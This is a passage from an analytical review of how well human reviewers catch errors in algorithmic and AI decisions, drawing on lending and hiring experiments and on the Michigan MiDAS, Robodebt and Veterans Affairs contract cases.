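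Chinese privacy law also prevented the company from keeping the applications it rejected. The data therefore omit applicants whom the AI wrongly rejected and the officer then refused, which are errors that got through review. Chen and colleagues argue that the omission hardly matters, because the company told them that officers rarely refused anyone the AI had approved, so the officer and the AI agreed in nearly all the missing cases. That is a reasonable defence of comparing the officers' profits with the AI's, but not of using the data to count these errors.

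Officers added more value when their notes recorded something from the conversation that the AI lacked, such as support from the borrower's family or the explanation for a lawsuit. They added less when they came from the borrower's home town, had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, or were working during the busiest hours. None of these factors explains much of the variation between loans.

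In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) varied how easily 428 lenders in the United States could adjust a model's recommendations. The lenders were suppliers that let business customers pay later and used an outside company's model to decide how much credit to give. The researchers randomly gave half of them a slider for raising or lowering the recommended credit limit. The other half saw the same recommendations and could still depart from them, but had no tool for doing so.

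Customers of the suppliers with the slider later paid more promptly, and their credit scores improved more. However, the slider detectably improved credit risk only among private firms with no public accounts and no presence on social media. Where suppliers competed for a customer, those with the slider took on more risk but also won more orders, so the added risk may have been a deliberate choice rather than an error. Costello sat on the advisory board of the company that supplied the model.

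Both studies suggest that lenders improve on a model when they have information the model lacks. Such information can't be enough by itself, though, because the managers in *Discretion in Hiring* also interviewed applicants and their exceptions still turned out badly. This may be because a loan officer can ask about a specific oddity in the accounts, whereas a job interview may leave only a general impression.

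Reviewers can also find errors without outside knowledge if the system's reasoning looks wrong. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment in which people evaluated loan applications with an algorithm. The experiment varied how much information the evaluators had and whether they saw the algorithm's reasons. People and algorithm together made better decisions than either alone, unlike the average combination in Vaccaro's meta-analysis. Evaluators were most likely to override the algorithm correctly when it seemed to contradict itself, as it would if it recommended refusal but listed a steady income and a clean credit history as the main reasons.

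Lu said in an interview for Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that the gains came from a small number of well-chosen corrections and that too much disagreement made decisions worse. Seeing the algorithm's reasons barely changed how often evaluators disagreed with it, but it made them better at choosing when to disagree. Wrongful refusals fell without a significant rise in risky loans. The article's introduction says officers did better when encouraged to question the AI, but the researchers varied what evaluators could see, so the experiment is poor evidence that simply telling staff to be more sceptical would help.

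An algorithm can outperform human underwriters without anyone reviewing its individual loans. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, in *Rise of the Machines*, report a randomised experiment in car lending in which an algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit than those handled by human underwriters and had a 6.8% lower default rate. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but the humans did worse on riskier and more complex ones. Because the humans worked in place of the algorithm rather than reviewing its decisions, the experiment can't show what a reviewer would have added. It does cast doubt on the common idea that firms should automate the easy cases and leave the hard ones to people. Hard cases are a good use of a loan officer's time only if she can find out something about them that the algorithm doesn't already have.

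### AI interviews as a source of information

In two large hiring experiments, the AI gathered information about applicants and people decided how to use it. In *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) studied an AI that interviews applicants for 30 to 40 minutes, asks follow-up questions and rates their skills in a report. The AI belongs to micro1, an online recruitment platform that two of the paper's four authors are affiliated with.

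For the first experiment, the researchers advertised four technical jobs, and 1,108 applicants completed the AI interview. They then randomly assigned each applicant either to recruiters who saw only the CV and a score for how well it matched the job, or to recruiters who also saw the interview report. A hiring manager interviewed all the finalists without knowing which kind of recruiter had chosen them. Of the finalists chosen with the report, 46% passed, compared with 29% of the others. The difference was 17.5 percentage points with a standard error of 8.5, so the true effect could plausibly be between about 1 and 34 points.

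The second experiment tested the AI interview as part of normal hiring for a junior software job with 34,493 applicants. Of the 35 finalists recruiters chose in each arm, 19 passed with AI interviews and 12 without, a difference of 20 percentage points. The standard error is 11.8 points, so the result is also consistent with no effect. Adjusting for differences between applicants, such as CV scores and age, raises the estimates from the two experiments to 29 and 26 points.

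These results fit the formal models' argument that an AI helps most when it has evidence the reviewer lacks. The CV scores were bunched near the top of the scale, so they barely separated the leading candidates. Many CVs also made misleading claims about skills, which the AI corrected. In the second experiment, 21% of those who completed the interview had listed at least one required skill for which the AI gave them the lowest possible rating.

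The experiments are much weaker evidence that recruiters catch the AI's errors. An independent software developer checked 180 of the AI's skill ratings and agreed with 96% of them, so recruiters had few errors to find. Each report linked to a video and transcript of the interview, but Aka and colleagues note that recruiters mostly didn't use the link. The recruiters did well because the report was good, and they would probably have missed a wrong rating.

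The AI interview also acted as a filter, because three-quarters of those invited in the second experiment (19,133 people) didn't complete it. Recruiters could still shortlist these people but in practice ignored them, so nobody knows how many would have passed the final interview. Passing that interview also isn't the same as doing the job well, and an AI interview may partly select people who are good at being interviewed.

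Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, had a much larger sample and data on who stayed in the job. A recruitment firm in the Philippines received about 70,000 applications for entry-level customer service jobs at 43 client companies. The researchers randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Every applicant then took a standard test, and a human recruiter reviewed the interview and the test before deciding whether to make an offer.

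| | Effect of AI instead of human interviews |
|---|---|
| Job offers, all applicants | 9.73% instead of 8.70% (12% more) |
| Job starts, all applicants | 18% more |
| Still employed after 30 days, all applicants | 17% more |
| Still employed after a month, among those who accepted an offer | 6% more |

Most of the 17% increase came from more applicants getting an offer. Among those who accepted one, retention improved by 6%. This is still encouraging, because it suggests that the AI interviews didn't simply make weak applicants look better. If they had, the extra hires should have dropped out faster and retention among those hired should have fallen. The researchers could draw this conclusion without knowing how rejected applicants would have done, because they compared all the applicants in each group.

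The recruiters gave higher interview scores to applicants the AI had interviewed than to those they had interviewed themselves, but they gave the scores from AI interviews less weight in their decisions and relied more on the language test. They may have been sensibly cautious about interviews they hadn't conducted, though the experiment can't show whether the change helped. The AI covered slightly more of the required topics than the human interviewers, but it had technical problems in 7% of interviews, and 5% of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI. After the study, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory position at the recruitment firm.

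Neither experiment measured the share of AI errors that recruiters caught, because the researchers didn't record which AI outputs were wrong and what recruiters did about them. The experiments show that people can make better decisions with information from an AI even when they hardly check it, as long as the information is reliable.

### Gender balance at a Danish recruitment agency

Decisions that are better on average can still treat one group worse, as the weakly followed AI in the Joint Research Centre's experiment did. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, looked for this in the records of 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. For each vacancy, Jobindex's recruiters contact about 20 people from a CV database. An AI first suggests 100 candidates, and the recruiter can look through them or go straight to a manual search.

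Kaya and Bogers measured gender balance by dividing the share of available women whom recruiters contacted by the share of available men they contacted. A ratio of 1 means the shares were equal, and a lower ratio means women were less likely than men to hear from the agency.

| Who chose the candidates | Ratio |
|---|---|
| AI alone (its top suggestions) | 0.70 |
| Recruiter alone, AI list skipped | 0.81 |
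| Recruiter who looked at the AI list, all candidates contacted | 0.85 |
| – candidates taken from the AI list | 0.79 |
| – candidates found by searching afterwards | 0.88 |

Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and AI together produce the fairest lists. The comparison between 0.81 and 0.85 doesn't support this well, because recruiters chose when to look at the AI's list, often based on the industry and how hard the job seemed to fill. The ratio also varies a great deal by occupation, and was 0.59 for electricians and 1.01 for secretaries and receptionists.

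The AI made a list for every vacancy, which allows a rough check. The ratio for its full lists was 0.66 where recruiters looked at them and 0.64 overall, which implies about 0.61 where recruiters skipped them. The same algorithm made all the lists, so this gap of about 0.05 must reflect differences between the vacancies. It is as large as the gap that Kaya and Bogers attribute to combining people with AI. For the AI's top suggestions alone, the gap between the two groups of vacancies is about 0.03, which would still account for most of their gap.

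The evidence that recruiters reduced the AI's imbalance is better, because it compares choices for the same vacancies. Where recruiters looked at the list, the ratio was 0.71 among the AI's top suggestions and 0.79 among the people recruiters contacted from the list. Jobindex hides candidates' names, photos and gender, so recruiters were probably not correcting a bias they could see. They may have valued qualifications that the AI underrated and that women on the list had more often. The agency doesn't learn who gets hired, so we can't tell from its records whether the more balanced lists led to more balanced hiring.

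### Override records from two public agencies

Some of the clearest records of what staff do with a score come from public agencies. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a computer system that sorted unemployed people into three categories, based on their personal details and their answers to a clerk's questions. The category determined what help a person could get. Clerks could change the category, but did so in fewer than one in a hundred cases.

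A low override rate can mean that the system is accurate, but a rate this low also limits how many errors the clerks can have caught. If the system had put 10% of people in the wrong category, the clerks would have corrected fewer than one in ten of those errors, even if every change they made was right. They could have caught most of the errors only if the system was remarkably accurate, and sorting people by how far they are from finding work is imprecise. Critics attributed the low rate to clerks' lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors and belief that the computer was objective.

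Staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a software fault caused the tool to miscalculate some scores. Researchers later worked out the correct scores and reported in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

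The fault accidentally introduced errors like those an experimenter would plant, but in a real workplace and with real consequences. The researchers could identify a wrong score by recalculating it, without knowing what later happened to the child, so the study avoided the problem of selective labels. But this method can't show that the staff's decisions were right, because a correctly calculated score can still be wrong about a family.

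The two agencies differed in the information, time and authority that staff had. In Allegheny, staff had the caller's account and could look up the family's history, so they could form a view of the risk that didn't depend on the score. Much of what a Polish clerk knew about a person came from the same questions that the computer had scored. Assessing reports was the hotline staff's main task, whereas clerks assigned a category as one step in registering someone. Both could override the system. In Allegheny, this required a supervisor's approval, which was an extra hurdle but also gave staff a procedure for disagreeing and meant that the organisation shared responsibility for the result. A clerk who expects trouble for changing a category has only formal authority to do so, which makes the review nominal. The comparison can't show which of these differences mattered most, because the agencies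 differed in all of them at once.

Professionals with their own information sometimes pay very little attention to a score. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised field experiment in college admissions. It tested whether experts' decisions changed with arbitrary differences between predictions, such as when two equally good models disagree about the same applicant. The decisions hardly changed. This protects applicants from the quirks of a particular model, but experts who barely respond to a score also get little benefit from an accurate one.

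### What recruiters and managers say about their review

For *Resume-ing Control* (2026), Surati, Bellini and Black interviewed 22 people who recruit staff in the United States and use generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that write text). Most said that they made the decisions and that the AI only did low-level work. The work they described included writing job descriptions, interview questions and scoring guides, as well as screening CVs and summarising interviews.

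One recruiter said she could "almost blindly" move forward the 15% of applicants an AI agent had approved. She still felt in control, because she was responsible for the result and the bot did only what she told it. Another said she didn't need to double-check the applicants her screening tool filtered out. A third passed AI summaries of interviews to the hiring manager. He said the transcripts were available, but "it's very uncommon that someone will actually go and review them."

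These recruiters did have the final say, in the sense that they could have rejected anything the AI produced. But a recruiter who forwards a summary unread has no way to know whether it needs changing. Surati and colleagues also found that many recruiters had little choice about using AI, because their employers demanded it or because applicants were using it to send in more and more polished applications.

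The sample of 22 people is small and may not be typical. The researchers contacted 560 people, and most of the participants came from that group. People willing to talk about using AI may be more enthusiastic or more worried about it than others. Three participants left out details of their work because of company policy. But the participants' accounts of unread transcripts match what Aka and colleagues observed on the micro1 platform, where recruiters could open the video with a click and mostly didn't.

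People's confidence in their own judgement is also a poor guide to results. One of the Chinese loan officers said that with more than ten years' experience, he and his colleagues judged better than the model. On average they improved on it slightly, but they also made two loans in five less profitable. In the Philippines, the firm's recruiters wrongly predicted that AI interviews would lead to fewer offers and lower retention.

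A larger survey covers managers' views on oversight but not their practices. For *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) questioned managers at 1,435 German firms in mid-2026, through a regular survey by the economic research institute ZEW. They asked the managers to imagine that their firm needed extra capacity for entry-level work. Some read that the work was standardised, and others that it required judgement and knowledge of the context. The second group was 0.54 points less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI instead of hiring someone, and rated human oversight of the AI's output 0.15 points more important.

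The managers' instinct is sound, because errors in such work are harder to spot and may do more harm. But Beck's experiment with company reports suggests that complex work is also where oversight is least likely to succeed. Rost and Stephany asked how important oversight was, but not who would do it or how much time they would have. A manager can rate oversight as very important and still give a recruiter only four hours to review 200 applications.

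## Case reports: wrong decisions that passed through human hands

Inquiries and lawsuits can show what reviewers had in front of them in more detail than most field studies, because investigators read internal emails and question officials under oath. But they examine a system only after it has failed, so they can't show how often review fails. If they find that reviewers were rushed, that may not explain the failure, because reviewers may be just as rushed in offices where review works. Michigan is a partial exception, because the state later re-examined tens of thousands of fraud findings, some made by software alone and some that staff had worked on.

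Michigan's system and Australia's Robodebt scheme automated rules written by officials and did not use machine learning. The third case, from 2025, involved generative AI.

### Michigan's unemployment fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used software called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide whether people had obtained benefits by fraud. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described the process in *Opinion and Order Denying Motions*, a 2020 pretrial ruling in a lawsuit by five claimants. When an employer's records conflicted with a claim, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, which she had 10 days to answer online or 14 by post. If she didn't reply, MiDAS recorded that she had deliberately deceived the agency. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if she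 also indicated that she hadn't meant to give false information.

The main false premise was therefore that silence or a ticked box proved intent, which the software had no way of judging. A second false premise concerned wages. Employers often reported pay by the quarter, and the agency could spread the total evenly over the weeks, including weeks when the person had been out of work and claiming benefits.

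The agency's records list one of the five, Khadija Cole, as earning exactly $733.45 in each of the 13 weeks from early April to the end of June 2014. The court saw evidence that the agency had averaged her pay, and an average can't show which weeks she worked. The agency demanded that she repay $4,706 in benefits and pay a penalty of four times that amount. Cole later admitted fraud in a settlement with the agency during her bankruptcy, so her case doesn't prove that she owed nothing.

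Agency staff could have caught both kinds of error, since they opened many of the cases and decided some of them. CSG Government Solutions, a consulting firm that advised the agency, had recommended that the software only propose decisions for an examiner to review. Examiners would have needed a manager's approval to disagree with the software, and the recommendation mentions no such requirement for agreeing. The agency instead let the software close cases by itself. Examiners who decided cases applied the same rules as the software, including one that required a finding of fraud if the claimant hadn't returned the questionnaire.

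In the log of Michelle Davison's case from that period, staff names appear beside every step except one. Her former employer said she had quit, while she said she had been laid off. In October 2014 the agency posted a questionnaire to an address in Flint that she thinks she had already left. Two weeks later it sent a decision to the same address, which came back as undeliverable. In December she phoned the agency about her online account and gave her new address, but nobody sent the questionnaire again. In January 2015 the agency issued another fraud finding and charged her $6,222 plus a $740 penalty. She says she found out when the tax authorities withheld her refund. She appealed late and won in May 2017.

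The returned letter was a good reason to doubt that Davison's silence meant anything. But an examiner who noticed it would have had to depart from the agency's rules to act on it. The review was nominal because the examiner had a role in the decision but almost no scope to reach a different one.

In other cases it is unclear whether a person made the decision. An employee opened three fraud cases against Kristen Mendyk, and the software moved each one from pending to closed within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m., but the agency's witness testified that an examiner had made the decisions. The companies that helped build the system argued that people, not software, had decided most of the plaintiffs' cases. The judge said this missed the point because the rules compelled the same result whoever applied them.

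Some staff evidently had doubts. CSG advised the agency to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination" because they thought it too harsh on claimants. The consultants treated this reluctance as a fault, though it was one of the few safeguards in the process. CSG also suggested clearer wording for the questionnaire, including the amount of money at stake, but the agency didn't adopt it. The new form didn't tell people that failing to reply would lead to a finding of fraud.

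More staff handled the cases later, when the agency was collecting the money. According to a second ruling from 2021, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, the head of the collections unit had no power to stop a collection. When people phoned with questions about the decision itself, her staff told them to hang up and call customer service. Staff in another unit assembled files for use against claimants who had gone bankrupt, but did not review the documents.

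That left claimants to challenge errors by appealing within 30 days. Those who appealed usually won. The radio network Michigan Public (2016) reported that, according to the state's Auditor General, only 8% of fraud findings were upheld on appeal. But appeals settled just 4,955 of the roughly 67,700 fraud cases from the MiDAS period, about 7%. Many people didn't see the notices in time. Government Technology, a trade magazine, reports that the software reviewed claims from as far back as 2007, so some letters concerned benefits that people had stopped receiving years earlier. The agency posted other notices to online accounts that people no longer used. Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead plaintiff, admitted deleting the agency's email alerts because she was no longer claiming benefits. With the penalty, an alleged overpayment of $7,095 had become a debt of $34,475.

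The agency's own staff told the director that the system was finding fraud too often, and in August 2015 she switched off its automatic fraud decisions. A lawyer who ran the agency's policy unit testified that he had earlier recommended against the fraud rules, without success. In November 2015 the U.S. Department of Labor formally found that automatic fraud decisions broke federal regulations.

The state has paid for the errors at least twice. It said in 2017 that it was refunding more than $20.8 million, and the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) announced final approval of a separate $20 million settlement. In the five claimants' federal lawsuit, however, an appeals court held in 2023 that two of the agency's supervisors were immune from the claims of the four remaining plaintiffs. The ruling, available as FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute,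 Inc*, reasoned that the agency had sent these four notices and given them a chance to appeal before taking any money, and that no clearly established law made this inadequate. The chance to appeal therefore counted as a legal safeguard whether or not people used it, although it led to errors being found only for the few who did.

### Did staff involvement reduce Michigan's errors?

The state's first review covered 22,427 fraud findings that the software had made alone. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that 93% were wrong, and Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* puts the number of wrong findings at 20,965. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) says the agency then reviewed cases in which the software had raised the suspicion but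 staff had later become involved and been in contact with the claimant.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives final figures for everyone who had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed:

| | Decided by software alone | Referred to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud findings re-examined | 40,195 | 22,589 |
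| Share reversed | 85% | 44% |
| Number reversed (approximate) | 34,200 | 9,900 |

The figures are not enough to show that human review halved the error rate, because nobody assigned cases to the two groups at random and the figures omit people whom investigators cleared.

The published figures are consistent with very different catch rates, depending on how many of the referred accusations were wrong to begin with. Suppose 85 in every 100 were wrong, as in the other group. If investigators upheld all 15 correct accusations, they must also have upheld about 12 wrong ones, since 12 out of 27 is 44%. They would then have caught 73 of the 85 errors, or 86%. But if only 44 in every 100 referred accusations were wrong, investigators could have upheld every accusation, catching no errors, and 44% of their findings would still have been wrong.

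The truth probably lies between them. Investigators had some contact with claimants, which must have cleared up some misunderstandings. But people the agency could reach were also less likely to be those whose only fault was not answering a letter, so the referred cases may well have contained fewer errors from the start. The split between the groups also seems to have changed during the review, since the agency counted about 28,000 cases with staff involvement in early 2017 and 22,589 by August. Its witnesses used the word "examiner" loosely, so some of the cases in the second column may have involved very little review.

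Whatever the investigators caught, nearly 10,000 findings that they had worked on did not survive a second look. A progress report from May 2017 explains why. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) covers the first 14,454 cases with staff involvement, of which the agency had reversed 6,872:

| Reason for reversal | Share of reversals |
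|---|---|
| The agency had averaged wages over a quarter | 72% |
| The agency reached the claimant and learned something new | 15% |
| Information had arrived after the decision | 7.5% |
| There had been no overpayment | 5% |
| A tribunal had sent the case back | 0.5% |

An investigator could probably have corrected very few of these errors by reading the file more carefully. In most cases, the file didn't show what the person had earned in a particular week, and only the employer or the claimant could supply that figure. An attentive investigator might have noticed that the wages were an average and refused to treat them as evidence, but she would still have had to ask one of them for the actual amount.

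The agency said that in most reversals across the whole review, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended fraud. Where it had averaged wages, it reversed the finding unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and it often had trouble getting one, so some of those people may have cheated. The 85% and 44% are best read as the share of fraud findings that the agency couldn't support on a second look. That is still a very poor result, because each finding carried a penalty of up to four times the alleged overpayment.

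### Robodebt and the averaged fortnight

Australia's Robodebt scheme was a national programme based on the averaging error. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the Department of Human Services took a person's annual employment income from tax records and divided it by 26, the number of fortnights in a year. It compared the result with what the person had reported earning in each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, it asked the person to prove that they hadn't under-reported their income. If they couldn't, it demanded repayment.

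A simplified example with invented benefit rules shows how this creates a false debt. A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight from July to December, the first half of the Australian tax year. She then loses her job and receives a benefit of $600 a fortnight from January to June, when she truthfully reports no earnings. The rules reduce the benefit by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $200.

| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
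|---|---|---|
| What she earned | $2,000 | $0 |
| What the scheme assumed she earned | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | $0 | $600 |
| Benefit due on the assumed earnings | – | $200 |
| Supposed overpayment | – | $400 |

Her total income of $26,000 is correct, but dividing it by 26 assigns half of it to months when she had no work. Over 13 fortnights the supposed overpayment comes to $5,200, but she owes nothing. The error doesn't cancel out over the year, because she isn't receiving any benefit from July to December, when the average is lower than her actual earnings.

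Suppose another woman really earned $1,000 every fortnight all year and hid it while claiming from January to June. Her annual income is also $26,000, but her $5,200 debt is genuine. A reviewer could not tell from the annual figure which woman was honest, and would need payslips or bank statements for the months in question. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who analysed the method for the later inquiry, wrote in Austaxpolicy that it was particularly unsuitable for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

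Compliance officers at the department could have caught the error, and before Robodebt they probably often did. According to passages from the Royal Commission's report reproduced by Self-Employed Australia, the department had used averaging only in limited circumstances, often when the recipient agreed that the average reflected their real income. Robodebt applied it automatically whenever the recipient didn't supply other information that the department accepted. The predicted savings depended on moving most of the process online and involving officers as little as possible.

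The scheme left recipients to check the figures. They knew better than anyone whether the figures were right, but they had to prove it, sometimes for wages from as far back as the 2010–11 tax year. The scheme began in 2015, so a person might need four- or five-year-old payslips from an employer they had left long before. Like the Michigan questionnaire, the system treated people who did not produce evidence as if they owed a debt.

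The false premise also got past people who reviewed the scheme as a whole. Government lawyers advised in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with social security law. The Royal Commission found that the proposal put to Cabinet in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. It was one of 51 budget proposals from the same portfolio, and ministers who read it had no particular reason to ask how the department would calculate the debts. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that an official at the Department of Human Services had intentionally misled colleagues in another department while they were preparing the proposal.

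The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, had much more reason to doubt the scheme. By the end of 2016 it had attracted heavy public criticism, including suggestions that it was unlawful. The Ombudsman opened an investigation and obtained the 2014 legal advice. But according to the Royal Commission, the advice came with a false explanation that the department had since changed the plan and that the lawyers' objection no longer applied. Officials withheld the instructions the lawyers had worked from, which would have shown that this explanation was false. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law, and the department, which had paused it in January, resumed it.

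The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a second official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It found no corrupt conduct by four other people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it, and it sent neither of the two officials' cases to prosecutors because there wasn't enough admissible evidence. More important for the question of review, the Ombudsman was an experienced investigator with months to work and had the crucial legal advice, but still reached the wrong conclusion. The Ombudsman was reviewing the department's account of the scheme, and the department controlled what was in it.

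Tribunals that heard individual appeals did better. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says that they rejected income averaging in many decisions while the scheme was running. Each decision could help the person who had appealed, but the department kept averaging other people's incomes. It stopped only after the government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of the method were unlawful.

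According to a summary of the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the government settled a class action in 2020 and reduced to zero all debts based wholly or partly on averaging. It also promised to repay what it had collected. The Royal Commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. It concluded that "people were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money", a passage quoted in the government's response, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

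### Contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs

Both older systems applied their rules exactly as written, but the tool that the U.S. Department of Veterans Affairs used on its contracts in 2025 could also misread a document. In June of that year the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation based on the tool's code and the contracts it had flagged. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience of government or health care, had written the first version on his second day at the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting body then run by Elon Musk. His program used OpenAI language models to read each contract and label it "munchable" if the department could do without it.

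The program gave the models only about the first 2,500 words of each contract, which contain little more than summary information. It also instructed them to extract the contract's total value, and they often returned the wrong number when a document contained several. They valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. Experts told ProPublica that the correct values were available in public databases.

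The wrong values were errors of fact that a reviewer could have checked in minutes, but the label was harder to check. Lavingia had told the models to spare contracts involving "direct patient care", which is a poor proxy for what a hospital needs. The models had no information about which contracts the law required, and they marked part of the department's own purchasing system as munchable. In another article, ProPublica describes a contract that was flagged because the work was administrative, even though the model's output described it as "essential to ensuring accurate medical records and billing".

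Wang, Zhang and Lu's loan evaluators were best at overriding an algorithm when it seemed to contradict itself, and this explanation would have given a reviewer a similar chance to override it. It isn't clear that reviewers saw such explanations. Lavingia said he gave department employees a list with the munchable contracts at the top and the rest below, and that others decided what to cancel. He said nobody cancelled a contract "without human review", and told ProPublica that he would never recommend simply following his code's output.

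The conditions for that review are only partly known. Earlier in the year, before Lavingia arrived, the cost-cutters had also marked contracts for cancellation, and staff said they sometimes had little time to defend them, in one case a few hours. An internal email from that period limited the justification to 255 characters, or about 40 words, so an employee who knew why a contract mattered might not have had room to explain it. These accounts don't establish that staff worked under the same limits when they reviewed the AI's list. Employees also said they couldn't see who made the final decisions.

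The department described a much more thorough process, in which contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times. Some evidence suggests that people did correct the tool. Lavingia said staff later fixed the wrong contract values. The tool had flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and the department said it had cancelled nearly 600 in total, so at least 1,400 of those flagged were still in place when ProPublica reported. Staff may have rejected the tool's advice on many of these or not reached them yet.

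ProPublica confirmed that the department had cancelled at least two dozen contracts on the list. One was for maintaining a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research, and another was for tools to measure and improve nursing care. This case offers much stronger evidence of wrong outputs from the tool than of wrong decisions by officials. The cancellations look questionable, but they may not have been mistakes, and officials might have chosen the same contracts without the tool.

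The errors came to light because a source gave ProPublica the code and the flagged contracts. Lavingia had also published a version of the code himself. ProPublica later reported that two senators had asked the department's inspector general to investigate the cancellations and their consequences for veterans. Scott Amey of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told ProPublica that the department's lack of openness gave no confidence that anyone had properly checked whether the cancelled contracts were wasteful. Nobody outside the department can measure the cost of the errors, or the share of them that reviewers caught, without its records of who reviewed each contract and why.

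### Why the reviewers missed the errors

In each case, one can ask whether the people who might have caught the error had the source material, the time, the authority to act and a reason to doubt.

| Who could have caught it | Source material | Time | Authority | Reason to doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan examiners | Often no weekly wages | Unclear, but the agency had a backlog | Only within fixed rules | Returned letters, identical weekly wages |
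| Michigan collections staff | Payment records | Unclear | None | Callers who questioned the decision |
| Robodebt recipients | Old payslips, if they had kept them | Unclear | Could only submit evidence | Knew what they had earned |
| Commonwealth Ombudsman | Legal advice without the instructions behind it | About three months | Over a public report, not over each debt | Public criticism and the 2014 advice |
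| Veterans' department staff | Full contracts and public databases | A few hours in an earlier round | Unclear | Implausible contract values |

The last column is the fullest. Nearly everyone had some reason to doubt, and several did, so these cases are rather different from the flight simulator, where students were free to ignore a false directive. An examiner who must find fraud when a form is missing is following her employer's rule, not giving the computer too much weight. The bankers and HR professionals in the Joint Research Centre's interviews said they would follow their employers' rules too. Training her to be more sceptical of computers would have changed little unless the agency had also changed the rule.

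However, hindsight makes the clues look stronger than they were. Thirteen identical weekly wages are suspicious to someone who knows about the averaging, but plenty of people on a fixed salary earn the same amount every week. A returned letter can mean that the claimant never got the questionnaire, or that she moved and didn't tell the agency. Investigators who know how a case ended can pick out the two or three facts that pointed to the right decision, but the examiner saw those facts among thousands of files in which similar ones meant nothing.

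Access to source material was most likely the decisive factor, at least in the two older cases. Reviewers in Michigan lacked weekly wages, those in Australia lacked fortnightly wages, and the Ombudsman lacked the instructions to the lawyers. In each case somebody had the missing document or could have found it, but the reviewer would have had to go outside the file to get it. At the veterans' department, by contrast, staff could open the whole contract, while the model had processed only the beginning, so their review had a real chance of improving on its output if they had time to use what they knew.

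The limits of people's authority also mattered. The Australian tribunals had the evidence, legal knowledge and power to overturn debts, and they did so, but the department kept repeating the error. In Michigan, the director and her advisers had the power to change the rules but saw few individual files. The agency separated the staff who heard complaints from those who made decisions, so even a collections clerk who was sure that a caller was telling the truth could only give out a phone number.

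Time is the hardest of the four conditions to judge from these records, because none of them shows how long an examiner spent on a file, which even a modest experiment would measure. Government Technology reports that cases carried over from before the new system made up a third of the Michigan agency's workload in 2014, so its staff were probably hurried. But an extra ten minutes with a file that contained only quarterly wages wouldn't have shown what someone earned in the second week of May, though a phone call to the employer of the same length might have.

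Cases in which review worked would be a useful comparison, but they rarely lead to an inquiry. The closest example is the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, where staff had information of their own and a procedure for disagreeing with the score. This fits the pattern in the table, but one well-studied success can't show that the same conditions would have been enough in Michigan.

The Michigan staff who alerted their director had noticed that the system was finding fraud too often; they hadn't worked out what was wrong in any single file. The mistakes made by the veterans' department's tool were also easier to see across many records than in one. A reviewer who opened one contract marked $34 million would have had to look up its true value to find the mistake, but anyone who sorted the tool's output by value would have seen the same figure more than a thousand times.

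## How one error spreads to many decisions

The veterans' department's tool could repeat one mistake so often because the same program processed all the contracts. An error can also spread between organisations when several employers or lenders use the same model, copy one another's records or train new software on old decisions.

Suppose 10,000 good applicants each apply to the same five employers, and each employer has a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting any one of them. The employers make about 10,000 wrong rejections in total, whether their errors are independent or identical. If the errors are independent, about three applicants are rejected by all five employers. If the employers use one model that makes identical errors for each of them, about 2,000 applicants are rejected by all five and the other 8,000 by none.

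Reviewers could limit the damage. If a recruiter at each of the five firms independently catches 40% of the shared model's wrong rejections, the share of good applicants rejected by every firm falls from 20% to 1.6%. If the recruiters all catch and miss the same errors, perhaps because they read the same misleading summary, the share falls only to 12%.

### Employers that use the same model

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove mathematically that a shared algorithm can lower the overall quality of hiring even if it is more accurate than the recruiters it replaces. In their model, two firms hire one person each from the same pool, in random order. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own recruiter or a more accurate algorithm that both can use, and hires the highest-ranked person still available.

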